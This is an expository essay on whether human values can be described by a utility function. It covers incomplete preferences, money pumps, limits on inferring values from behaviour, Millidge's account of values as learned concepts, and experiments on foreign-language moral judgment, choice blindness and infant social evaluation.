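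Others, notably John Broome, think "better" is vague in such cases, as "bald" is for a man with thinning hair. This would fit Millidge's view that value concepts have no sharp boundaries. Chang objects that we may settle a vague case by arbitrarily making the concept more precise, but how two careers compare never makes it permissible to choose between them by tossing a coin. This objection won't persuade anyone who thinks it is fine for Priya to toss a coin. But either view is a problem for a single utility function, which must rank law above design, below it or level with it.

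Chang wants to design AI systems around such choices. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project she leads to build simple models of how this would work. In recruitment, for example, a system would compare candidates on several criteria and, if two were on a par, refer the choice to the hiring committee. The committee's answer would also affect how the system handled later candidates.

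Chang thinks only humans can give this answer. As Michael Cheng reports in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang argued in a February 2025 talk that a person who faces options on a par can make one of them more valuable by committing to it. A machine might predict that commitment, but the added value doesn't exist until the person makes it. If Chang is right, no function that a developer fits to Priya's past judgments can determine which career is better for her, because neither is better yet.

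The proposal requires both a system that can recognise when options are on a par and a person who has time to answer. However, Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents which optimise several objectives at once cannot, by design, identify incommensurable options, and that keeping a human in the loop is not enough in many of the settings where such agents make decisions.

### Several functions instead of one

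Gaps in a ranking rule out a single utility function, but not a mathematical description. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that preferences over gambles can do without completeness. If they satisfy the other von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, with continuity in a suitably strong form, there is a set of utility functions for which

A is at least as good as B if and only if E[u(A)] ≥ E[u(B)] for every function u in the set,

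where E[u(A)] is the expected utility of A. The functions work like the children in the earlier example, whose parent ranks one plan above another only when they all agree.

Two functions are enough to describe Priya, one for financial security and one for creative work:

| Option | Security | Creativity |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 3 |
| Law with £500 more | 8.2 | 3 |
| Design | 4 | 7 |
| Clerical work | 5 | 2 |

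The improved law job is better than the original because it scores higher on security and no lower on creativity. But both law jobs score higher than the design job on security and lower on creativity, so she ranks neither against it. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument.

The functions also predict how she will rank gambles. She doesn't rank design against clerical work, because design is more creative but clerical work is more secure. But a coin toss between law and design has an expected score of 6 for security and 5 for creativity, both higher than clerical work's scores, so the functions predict that she will prefer the coin toss to clerical work.

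If a designer added the two scores to get a single score, law and design would get 11 each and the improved law job 11.2. The sum matches Priya's preferences wherever she has one, but it also ranks the improved law job above design, and she denies that it is better. Using a set of functions avoids adding preferences she doesn't have. But it doesn't determine which career she should choose, and it doesn't show whether the careers are on a par, as Chang thinks, or can't be compared at all.

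### Money pumps

A common argument for consistency is that inconsistent people can lose money. The collector who would pay a pound for each swap in a circle of prints could pay three pounds and end up with the Monet he started with. A similar trick works on reversed preferences. Suppose a man would pay or accept $5 for a long shot and $4 for a safe bet, but would choose the safe bet if offered both. A trader could sell him the long shot for $5, swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for $4. The man would lose a dollar and could lose another the same way. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump and conclude that rational preferences contain no circles.

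A commenter on *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, an older post on the forum LessWrong, wondered why its readers hadn't grown rich from money pumps if people really lack utility functions. He guessed that most people ignore clever-looking bets because they suspect a trick. That explains why few people lose their savings to money pumps, but it doesn't show whether their preferences are reasonable.

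Incomplete preferences can also lead to a loss. If Priya holds the improved law offer, she might swap it for the design job, which is no worse, and then swap the design job for the original law job, which is no worse than design. She would have lost £500 a year and gained nothing in return.

In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a rule that prevents this by forbidding you to choose an option worse than one you have already turned down. Priya can still move to design, but after that she must refuse the original law job, because she has turned down the same job with better pay. The rule protects her without requiring her to rank law against design. But she must remember her past offers, because what she may choose depends on them.

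John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with incomplete preferences still has a reason to complete them. Suppose Priya's employer will offer her one of two changes to her job, with equal probability. One raises her security score by 3 and lowers her creativity score by 1, and the other raises creativity by 3 and lowers security by 1. She ranks neither change above her current job, so she may refuse whichever she is offered. But if she resolves beforehand to accept either, she can expect to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 on each score. If she makes enough resolutions like this, she will act as though she had a fixed exchange rate between security and creativity, and therefore a single utility function.

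This is a good reason for her to adopt some exchange rate, but her values don't determine which one. She would accept both changes whether the two scores counted equally or either counted twice as much as the other. The resulting function would describe partly what she valued before and partly what she had decided.

### Mistakes and values

A smoker who says he wants to quit but lights another cigarette may be failing to act on his values, or he may value smoking more than he admits. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that his behaviour alone can't show which is true, even to an observer who knows what he would do in every possible situation.

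In this model, a person has two components. The reward function R measures how good each action is in each situation. The planner p turns this reward into behaviour, written p(R), and includes every bias and weakness that affects how the person acts. An observer knows the behaviour and wants to work out both p and R.

Any reward function fits any behaviour, because the planner could be one that produces this behaviour whatever the reward. That is unsurprising, since many explanations fit any set of facts, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure the simplicity of each explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Three absurd explanations of the smoker turn out to be very simple:

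- He values nothing, and his planner just makes him do what he does.
- At every moment he values doing exactly what he does, and he always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- At every moment he hates what he does, and he always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The second explanation gives him the same kind of utility function as the man who walked round the lamp post. Each explanation needs only a program for his behaviour plus a few extra lines. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than that. The absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest.

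A sensible explanation also has an opposite that predicts the same behavior and takes only a few more symbols to describe. Suppose the smoker wants to be healthy but is weak-willed. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives a smoker who wants to be ill but is bad at it in the corresponding way.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. It has to include how strong each bias is and, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgments about what counts as irrational, which differ between cultures and can change when someone hears a new argument. Even if the conjecture is wrong, simplicity is still not enough to distinguish the sensible explanation from its opposite.

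Their example is a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls instead of folding. She may want to win money and think that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and conclude from his confidence that his hand is stronger. The reward functions in these two cases are exact negatives of each other. We could watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but we would again have to assume that she pursues her goals sensibly to interpret what we saw. We could also examine how her brain reaches the decision, if we knew which parts represented her cards and which represented Bob's behaviour.

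More observation helps if we know how someone plans. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that observing people in sufficiently different environments can yield a reward function that also works in new ones. Without an assumption about planning, however, no number of observations would remove the uncertainty that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, which is a barrier in principle to learning values from behaviour alone. They call the assumptions that would remove this uncertainty *normative*, because making them requires judging what counts as a reasonable goal or a nearly rational action.

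Researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose what is best for them and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. This accounts for random mistakes, but a smoker who is trying to quit and gives in every evening would look like someone who prefers to smoke. Researchers can instead assume a particular bias, such as hyperbolic discounting, in which people give so much extra weight to the immediate future that they abandon earlier plans. This would fit the smoker well. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that the amount of uncertainty left about the reward depends on the model of behaviour assumed. No such model is close to complete. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares fully explaining how preferences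 produce behaviour to answering many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science.

People's own judgments could also supply assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about who is acting irrationally, and infer that they must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. A designer might therefore count an action as a mistake if the person later regrets it and his friends agree. That would probably settle the smoker's case, though even the order of the questions can change how people judge their own values.

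It is less clear what to assume about the gamblers who chose the safe bet but asked a higher price for the long shot. In 1971 Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote that one need not call this irrational. A year later, after the casino experiment, they called the prices biased and suggested that the shortcuts people use to set prices can misrepresent their underlying values. But the players' choices and prices don't show that the prices, rather than the choices, were mistaken.

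## How values could form as concepts learned from language

The gamblers who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other may not have had a single ranking of the bets. Millidge's account of how values form could explain why. He thinks a person's values come from several learning systems that can disagree, and that most of the content of those values comes from the surrounding culture.

He treats it as widely accepted that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, learn from reward and that the sensory areas of the cortex learn by prediction. He describes his explanation of how these systems together produce values as speculative, and the underlying neurophysiology as highly contentious. In the discussion below his essay, he adds that he is least certain about part of the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead on which his account of planning depends.

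### From rewards to concepts

Food, warmth and the end of pain are rewarding without any learning, and the basal ganglia strengthen whatever behaviour led to them. Millidge calls the resulting habits "shards", a term he takes from the shard theory of Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, so the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or to tell a joke, gain influence over later decisions. Each habit has its own history of rewards, so the habits need not be consistent with one another. Someone may joke with friends and keep silent at work without any goal that both habits serve.

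Most people in rich countries have enough to eat and somewhere warm to sleep. Millidge thinks strong innate rewards are therefore sparse for them, so they decide what to do based on their expectations of what a person in their position should do, which come mostly from their culture. He thinks this is why social roles strongly influence people in comfortable times but lose that influence when following them threatens basic needs. For example, a waiter may stay polite to rude customers for a whole shift but abandon the role if the kitchen catches fire.

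These expectations depend on concepts such as "generous" and "selfish". Millidge thinks children acquire them mainly by learning to predict what they see and hear, much as a language model learns by predicting text. Suppose six-year-old Nora can often predict what her grandmother will call generous. She needs a concept of generosity to do this, but she doesn't yet need to care about it. Such concepts become prominent in her mind because they help explain what people do and adults constantly use them to judge one another and teach their children.

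Nora starts to care about generosity once the concept has a positive valence for her. Words like "good" already have one, and her grandmother uses them whenever she talks about generosity. Nora also gets praise when she shares. Millidge thinks a reward model in her brain learns from this to score concepts as well as sights and tastes, so the cortex can influence the rewards that train it. For example, he points out that people fear a real snake but not a photograph of one, because the cortex overrides the alarm from older parts of the brain. Similarly, the thought of having been generous can become rewarding for Nora even when nobody praises her.

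She can then use the concept to plan. When her cousin arrives without any lunch, she imagines what a generous girl would do and does that, rather than working out the consequences of everything she could do. Millidge thinks most deliberate planning works this way, because people are slow at following long chains of consequences and easily lose track of them.

With practice this becomes a habit of thought. Millidge thinks such habits matter more to values than habits of behaviour do, and that shard theory has its emphasis wrong. A habit of thought can also outlast the value behind it, as when a man who left his church years ago still judges his actions by what the priest would have said.

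### A toy model of valence

Millidge thinks that concepts have positions in an approximately linear space, and that the reward model gives similar scores to concepts that lie close together. He gives no numbers, but a space with two coordinates is enough to show what follows. Let the value of a concept be

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are its coordinates and w₁ and w₂ are weights learned from past rewards. Suppose that Nora, now grown up, has the weights (1, 0). The first coordinate measures how strongly she associates a concept with things she admires. The second measures how strongly she associates it with routine administration, which leaves her cold.

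Her council proposes a charge for driving into the town centre. At first she thinks of it as one more form to fill in, which places it at (0.1, 0.9), so its value is 1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9 = 0.1. For months, people she follows mention the charge alongside clean air and children cycling to school, without giving her a reason to think it would lead to either. She learns to expect the phrases together, and the charge moves to (0.5, 0.5). Its value is now 0.5, although she has heard no new argument, received no reward and kept the same weights.

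Rewards could produce the same score by changing the weights instead. With weights of (0.5, 0.5), the charge in its old position would get 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. But the new weights would also change her other opinions. A park at (0.9, 0.1) would fall from 0.9 to 0.5, whereas moving the charge would not change the park's score. Millidge allows for both kinds of change but thinks new information, which moves the concepts, is perhaps the more common cause. A conversation or a move abroad could then change someone's values without any reward or punishment.

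Millidge explains ideology by the same mechanism. A view on road charges implies nothing about school uniforms, but if Nora's friends favour the charge and also want to abolish uniforms, she will keep hearing the two positions together. Some of the charge's valence then spreads to abolishing uniforms. He credits the blogger Scott Alexander with describing this pattern in 2014, though not in terms of vector spaces.

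Millidge thinks almost all propaganda exploits this spreading, but he doesn't see the mechanism as simply a defect. Anyone who keeps learning by prediction and rarely gets direct rewards has to judge most new things by their resemblance to familiar ones. Agreeing with one's allies may also have served our ancestors better than working everything out from first principles.

Contradictions arise because nothing forces the scores to be consistent. Nora's family praised both honesty and tact, so both have high scores. When her brother asks what she thinks of his terrible novel, her answer may depend on which of the two comes to mind. Or she may act on neither and change the subject, because that ended arguments when she was small. Millidge attributes much of people's failure to live up to their professed values to this mismatch between what they have learned to think good and what they have learned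 to do.

### Is the score a utility function?

The toy model gives every concept a real number, so at any one moment Nora has a complete and transitive ranking of concepts, and V is a utility function for that ranking. Millidge's statement that the learned reward function "is not a mathematical utility function" is therefore false for this simple model. His account supports the weaker claim that no single utility function describes her for long, or for every way of describing her options.

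The function is unstable because the coordinates change as Nora learns. A new library at (0.3, 0.7) used to have a higher value than the road charge, but it has a lower value now that the charge's coordinates have changed. Millidge points out that the brain has no protected area of memory where an unchanging utility function could be stored. A different function for each month might still describe Nora well, but anyone who wanted to act on her values would have to decide which month's function to use.

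V also scores concepts rather than outcomes, so two descriptions of the same outcome can have different values. "A tax on drivers" and "a fund for clean air" may refer to the same policy yet be far apart as concepts. We would expect such a function to produce the result of the disease problem, in which people chose differently after reading about deaths than after reading about lives saved.

Gambles are also a problem, because their scores need not match their expected utility. If Nora thinks of an even chance of two prizes simply as "gambling", it gets that concept's score, whatever that is.

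One could remove the inconsistency by counting "the charge as she thought of it in March" and "the charge as she thought of it in June" as separate options, but as with the collector's prints, this predicts nothing. Learning how experience moves the concepts and changes the weights would be more informative. One could then write her valuation as a function of the description she hears and everything she has experienced so far. Millidge's account does not rule out such a function in principle. But the function would include the valuations she would hold after any propaganda she might be exposed to, and would not determine which valuations deserve to count as hers.

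### "Good" and "chair"

Millidge expects "good" to be no more exact than "chair" because he thinks both concepts form the same way. People compress a vast amount of speech and experience into a concept that helps them predict, and a rough concept is usually good enough. It hardly matters, for example, if someone can't decide whether a beanbag is a chair. He compares philosophers who seek an exact moral system to linguists who seek a grammar that explains every idiosyncrasy of a language. He thinks only a perfect record of every existing text could do that, and such a record would not be a theory of the language.

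However, a concept can be exact even if people learn it from speech. Children learn what an even number is from what others tell them, and the rules of arithmetic determine whether any number is even, including numbers nobody has mentioned. Millidge therefore also needs to claim that no such rules determine what counts as "good". People's values conflict and change, which is some evidence for this, but people could also disagree about something exact if they were bad at working it out.

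In the essay, Millidge called the philosophers' hope doomed. Steven Byrnes, whose research on the brain's innate drives helped inspire the essay, thought this went too far. He would have said only that there is no particular reason to expect the philosophers to succeed. Millidge accepted the correction, saying that he gives them very low odds but that success is "not a logical impossibility".

Another commenter thought the odds of success depend on what the system has to do. They considered it hopeless to reduce all human behaviour to one measure, but saw a better chance for a system that is allowed to contain several values and to depart from what people do now. There may then be more than one coherent system and no agreement about which is best.

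Even if a utility function exists, writing it down would take much more than listing its weights. In a discussion of *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post that argues for a simple structure behind human values, one participant suggested that language models represent goodness along very few directions in their latent space. Another objected that such a direction works only because the model already understands goodness. A model may have a single direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number. Similarly, the weights (1, 0) don't explain Nora's values to someone who doesn't know where her concepts lie.

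The first participant replied that the full description can't be enormous either. Some models with a decent representation of goodness fit into eight gigabytes, along with everything else they have learned. A person could not write that much by hand, but an ordinary laptop can store it.

### Affect as a value function

Seven years before Millidge's essay, *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) proposed that values are concepts with a positive or negative charge. Sotala starts from reinforcement learning, where a *value function* gives each situation a number for the future rewards expected from it. A winning lottery ticket has a high value in this sense, even though holding it is not pleasurable in itself. An animal has to treat similar situations alike to learn such a function efficiently, so Sotala expects it to develop concepts that group situations by the rewards they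 lead to.

Sotala's example from AI is a DeepMind program that learned to play 49 Atari games. In its internal representation of Space Invaders, game states with similar value lay close together even when they looked different on the screen. Sotala suggests that human values are likewise concepts that group situations in which we have received rewards, and that we come to value these situations for their own sake. The value function may be encoded at least partly in affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling associated with a concept.

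If Sotala is right, affect should vary with the state of the body and should spread from one situation to others that lead to it. He finds signs of both. Rats usually dislike intensely salty tastes but like them when they are short of salt. A man who turns down trips to the zoo because he fears snakes may come to dread being invited, and later any occasion where someone might invite him. Suppose seeing a snake has a value of −8 for him, and the value halves with each step back. Visiting the zoo then has a value of −4, accepting an invitation −2, and coffee with a friend who loves zoos −1. Reinforcement learning algorithms pass value back from each situation to the one before in much the same way.

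Sotala and Millidge both describe feelings spreading between related concepts, but the concepts are related in different ways. The fear of snakes spreads to whatever might lead to a snake, while the road charge gained value because Nora kept hearing about it alongside clean air, whether or not it would lead to clean air. The man can also discover his mistake by having coffee with his friend several times without zoos coming up. Nora may wait years for an experience that tests her view of the charge, and Millidge thinks direct experience corrects the reward model only slowly.

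Sotala objects to treating preferences as black boxes, which he considers a worse problem with utility functions than inconsistency. Someone who knows what people prefer, but not why, can't tell how their values apply to new circumstances. For example, American law once held that a landowner also owned the air above his land without limit. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed, since otherwise every transcontinental flight would expose the airline to countless lawsuits for trespass. A record of the landowners' old preference, without the reasons for it, would not have shown that they would lose little by this change.

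Choices can also misrepresent what someone wants at the time. In one test, children receive the treats from whichever tray they *don't* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get the two on the other, even though they understand the rule.

These objections count against functions fitted to choices alone. A function like V, which takes concepts as input, can at least score a new case by how closely it resembles old ones. But affect may be an incomplete guide to those scores, because people can want things they don't like, as in a compulsion. Sotala focuses on liking because it seems closer to what matters to people, and calls this a preliminary conjecture.

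### Innate drives and ideas that spread

Byrnes sees no reason to give words a special place in an account of human values. Many words have two meanings, and we easily value what one meaning refers to without valuing the other. Some people struggle to put their values into words, and people differ in how much they talk to themselves in their heads. Millidge replied that he means abstract concepts in general, which answers Byrnes but weakens his own claim. A child might have a concept of unfairness before she knows a word for it, like the child who had a concept of teddy bears. Language would then only refine a value she already held.

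They also disagree about whether innate rewards are sparse in comfortable lives. Byrnes thinks a person who is neither hungry nor cold still wants to impress her friends, and that this wish is as basic as wanting to eat. He borrows Alexander's example of someone who likes the thought of studying Swahili but dislikes studying it, and so keeps intending to start. Byrnes thinks people's wishes about which desires to have are more coherent than the desires themselves, because those wishes come largely from a single source, the drive for social status.

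Millidge agrees that status is innately rewarding, but thinks people pursue it through the values of those around them. A monk and a bond trader may want admiration equally and do opposite things to get it. Byrnes similarly says that social drives led him to think it good to act with integrity, but that he now has some desire to do so even when he is sure nobody would catch him doing otherwise.

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, which draws on Byrnes's work, gives innate drives a larger role. It argues that human values are learnable only because evolution restricted motivation to a few innate channels, and that we should expect such compression to make values inconsistent. The post applies a formula for how many demonstrations an observer needs to learn an expert's goals. If values had 1,000 independent features, learning them could take at least 20 billion demonstrations,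 while ten features would take roughly 200 times fewer.

A commenter objected that simple innate rewards can produce complicated values, because people's experience is complicated. In the toy model, for example, a single non-zero weight is enough to give Nora an opinion on everything she has heard of. So Byrnes could be right about what drives people while Millidge is right about where most of the detail in their values comes from.

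Jan Kulveit raised a different worry, quoting his earlier post *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*. He thinks the conscious, talking part of the mind may be mainly occupied with social norms and justifying the person's actions. The values people express could then be the ones that spread well from person to person rather than the ones that matter most to them. For instance, someone's compassion might get diverted into recruiting for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

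Millidge agreed that this happens but doubted that it is necessarily bad, because an external goal can motivate people only by engaging drives they already have. He also noted that human values evolve as some spread better than others. He returned to competition in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), a talk on how human values might survive among many competing AI systems. Kulveit's worry matters for anyone who fits a function to what people say. If Ruth has learned to profess a duty to her father that she doesn't feel, the function might describe her community accurately but still get her own ranking wrong.

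Kulveit explains people's inconsistency with a model in which many parts of the mind each track something, such as hunger or status. A utility function may describe a single part better than the whole person. People should therefore be fairly consistent when they trade shares for money, but less so when they trade money against free time or friendship. In the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, Rohin Shah agreed that working out a human utility function and optimising it is unlikely to succeed. But he would rather use a less precise model, such as one large neural network, than a theory of interacting parts that could be wrong in its details.

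One reader thought Millidge's six observations fit average people today but not more reflective ones. The reader pointed to company founders and professional athletes, who pursue their goals very hard, and claimed to be working towards humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Millidge replied that people do optimise, but only approximately and by learned methods, so even the most driven are closer to the average person than to a true utility maximiser. He also took the reader's goal as support for his account, because no innate reward responds to extrapolated volition and no sense organ detects it, so the reader had come to care about something that exists only as an abstract concept.

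## What experiments show about values and language

Suppose Nora moves to Madrid and starts arguing about road charges in Spanish. If Millidge is right that most values are concepts people learn from language, switching languages might change what she favours. She might also accept a false account of her own values if someone read it to her, because she would have little besides words to check it against. And an infant who can't yet talk should lack most of adults' values.

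How strictly these predictions follow depends on what "linguistic" means. In a narrow version of the hypothesis, a person can't hold or apply values without language. In a broad version, which is closer to how Millidge explained his view to Byrnes, values are abstract concepts that language helps to form but that may work without it afterwards.

### Moral dilemmas in a foreign language

Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, asked 317 people in the United States, Korea, France and Israel whether they would push a heavy man off a footbridge, killing him, if that were the only way to stop a runaway train from killing five people. Participants were randomly assigned to read the dilemma in their native language or in one they had learned later. Of those who read it in their native language, 20% said they would push him, compared with 33% in a foreign language.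 The Israeli group had only 18 members and showed an implausibly large difference, but without it the figures were still 21% and 31%.

A second experiment tested 725 people, some of them native Spanish speakers who had learned English and the rest native English speakers who had learned Spanish. Overall, 18% would push the man when asked in their native language and 44% when asked in the foreign one. The difference appeared in both groups: 47% of native Spanish speakers would push in English and 19% in Spanish, while 40% of native English speakers would push in Spanish and 18% in English. This counts against the explanation that Spanish itself, or the culture people associate with it, favours pushing, because both groups should then have been readier to push in Spanish.

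People who struggle with a foreign language might answer at random, which would push a low percentage up towards 50%. To check this, Costa and colleagues also asked about a train that people can divert with a switch, so that it kills one person instead of five. In either language, about 80% said they would pull the switch, whereas random answers would have lowered this figure. Among participants who also took a three-question reasoning test, those who took it in a foreign language did slightly better.

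As in the disease problem, no utility function that depends only on the number of deaths can explain people's choices in both languages. The results also suggest that words carry some of the valence that guides moral judgment. But the effect depends on a person's history with a language rather than on anything in the language itself. In the toy model, Nora's native word for "kill" has a strong negative valence because she has heard it in years of stories and warnings. The Spanish word refers to the same act, but its valence is weaker because she learned it from a vocabulary list.

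Costa and colleagues think a foreign language dulls emotion. In *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015) found that it dulled emotion in both dilemmas but changed judgments only in the footbridge dilemma, and that the weaker emotions didn't explain the change. In further scenarios, using a foreign language affected judgments when the proposed action broke a social or moral norm. The researchers conclude that people have less access to norms in a foreign language, which would make sense if people learn most norms as children, in their native language.

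Research on lying supports this explanation and fits Millidge's account. According to the review *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026), people who read about lies in a foreign language find malicious lies more acceptable and white lies less acceptable. Weaker norms would have both effects, because norms condemn malicious lies and approve of white ones.

Later research suggests that the effect is much smaller than it appeared in the first experiments. *Decision-making depends on language* (Del Maschio, Crespi and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of 91 experiments, which had 13,886 participants in total. About four-fifths of the experiments used moral dilemmas, and the rest used risky choices such as the disease problem. On average, using a foreign language multiplied the odds of the utilitarian or unbiased answer by 1.34. That would raise the share of people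 who push the man from 18% to about 23%, rather than 44%.

The results also varied widely. Del Maschio and colleagues estimate that in 95% of similar new studies, the odds would be multiplied by between 0.29 and 6.11. A factor of 0.29 is a large effect in the opposite direction. If effects follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, this range implies that only about two in three new studies would have an effect in the usual direction, although the researchers expect the great majority to find one.

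*Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) analysed moral judgments separately, using data from 9,672 participants. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations. It was 0.32 in dilemmas like the footbridge, where someone harms another person directly, but was not reliable in less personal dilemmas or in judgments of everyday behaviour. *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) also confirmed the effect for footbridge dilemmas, and found that people who knew the foreign language better were less likely to choose the utilitarian answer. Del Maschio and colleagues, however, found no reliable influence of proficiency.

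People can become more willing to push the man without caring more about saving lives. The 2026 review cites several studies in which using a foreign language weakened both people's concern for good outcomes and their attachment to moral rules, but weakened the attachment to rules more. Someone who cared a little less about the five people on the track, and much less about the rule against killing, would be more willing to push. *Beyond Trolleyology*, an article on how psychologists study moral dilemmas, suggests that a small average effect could mean either that the phenomenon is unreliable or that a foreign language affects several parts of moral judgment.

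People's values seem fairly stable across languages. Even in Costa and colleagues' larger experiment, 56% of the people who used a foreign language refused to push the man.

### Defending an answer one never gave

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether people would accept false accounts of their moral views. They recruited 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some rated general principles, while others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should forbid large-scale e-mail monitoring intended to fight crime and terrorism.

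The researchers secretly reversed some of the participants' answers. Some of the statements on the questionnaire's first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When a participant folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that governments should forbid the monitoring would now find their mark next to a statement that governments should permit it. The researchers then asked each participant to read aloud and explain three answers, including two that had been reversed.

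Sixty-nine percent of the participants accepted at least one reversed answer. Three raters read transcripts of the participants' explanations without knowing which answers the trick had reversed. They all agreed that 53% of the participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

The reversals that people missed moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, so these people weren't indifferent to the questions. People noticed reversals of strong views more often, but still missed almost a third of those where they had marked 1 or 9. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing than others.

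Hall and colleagues think their results are a problem for theories that people judge by gut feeling and find reasons later, since the reversed statements should have felt wrong. The results fit Millidge's account better. A sentence about crime and terrorism might call up one set of associations when it contains "forbid" and another when it contains "permit", and a person could find either set convincing.

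However, the experiment is a weak test of the linguistic hypothesis. Hall and his colleagues had earlier swapped the jams and teas that people chose by taste and smell. Many people didn't notice, and gave reasons for choosing the one they had rejected. A liking for jam doesn't consist of words, so people may accept false feedback about any preference, whether or not it came from language. The participants in the park also saw their own handwriting on the survey, and a researcher summed up the reversed view and asked whether they agreed with it. Some may have trusted this evidence more than their memory. The park study gives good reason to doubt that a single survey answer expresses a settled value, but it is weak evidence that values are linguistic.

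### Before language and after it

If infants prefer kind characters to unkind ones, at least one value may come before speech. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported such a preference in 2007. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes their experiment. Infants aged 6 and 10 months watched a puppet try and fail to climb a steep hill. One character then bumped it up the hill and another bumped it down. The infants were more likely to reach for the helper.

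Critics replied that the infants might only have liked seeing the climber bounce, and so preferred whichever character they associated with it. Hamlin tested bouncing against social cues in new experiments, and concluded that infants favour the helper when the climber makes its goal clear by looking towards it.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the preference. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice repeated a related experiment in which a puppet tries to open a box. In the original, 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen the helper. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin. Sixteen of their 32 infants chose the helper, the result expected by chance. Lucca and colleagues later ran a coordinated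 replication in many laboratories. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* lists all three projects among the failures to replicate the preference.

That paper nevertheless reports a positive result of its own, with infants looking more at the helper in a scene with a ball. This may have worked when other attempts did not because the ball scene produces a larger effect than the hill or the box, or because looking is a more sensitive measure than reaching, which gives each infant only one choice. But it is less clear that an infant who looks longer at a character also likes it more.

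Even if infants reliably preferred helpers, we would learn little about most adult values. An 11-month-old has been hearing speech since birth, and may prefer helpers because they make useful companions. There was only mixed evidence in the same paper that infants could evaluate characters who behaved inconsistently. Nora has to judge the generosity of an uncle who gives lavish presents but never pays back a loan. Her concept of generosity could start from a few innate preferences even if she has to learn most of its content.

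Adults with aphasia, a loss of language after a brain injury such as a stroke, provide a different kind of evidence. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued in 2024 that language serves communication more than thought, partly because some people with severe aphasia can still reason. If the researchers are right, many of the concepts that people reason with presumably also survive the loss of language.

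*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015), however, reports that people with worse aphasia do worse on complex reasoning tasks such as Raven's Matrices, which involve finding the shape that completes a pattern. Both findings could be true, because a large injury may damage language along with nearby areas that reasoning needs. This would produce the correlation even if people never used words to solve the puzzles. But one person who reasons well with almost no language is enough to show that this kind of reasoning is possible without it.

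Some kinds of thinking may depend on language more than others. *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language*, a review of research on brain injuries, describes an early view, held by Head, that people with aphasia can do tasks that need only simple perception but fail at those that require symbols, even non-verbal ones. If he was right, someone with aphasia might find it harder to think about justice than to recognise a face.

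These tests measure reasoning, however, and a pattern puzzle can't show whether a man who has lost his speech still cares about keeping his promises. His case can count against the narrow version of the hypothesis, but he learned to care about promises long before his stroke, so it can't show whether he needed language to acquire that value. People who learned language late would be a better test. Baldo and colleagues report impaired reasoning after language delay as well, but that finding also concerns reasoning rather than values.

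### Does the brain calculate value?

Millidge's account requires something in the brain that scores concepts. The best evidence for scores of any kind comes from studies of monkeys choosing between juices. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported in 2006 that some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, track the value of the juice a monkey is offered.

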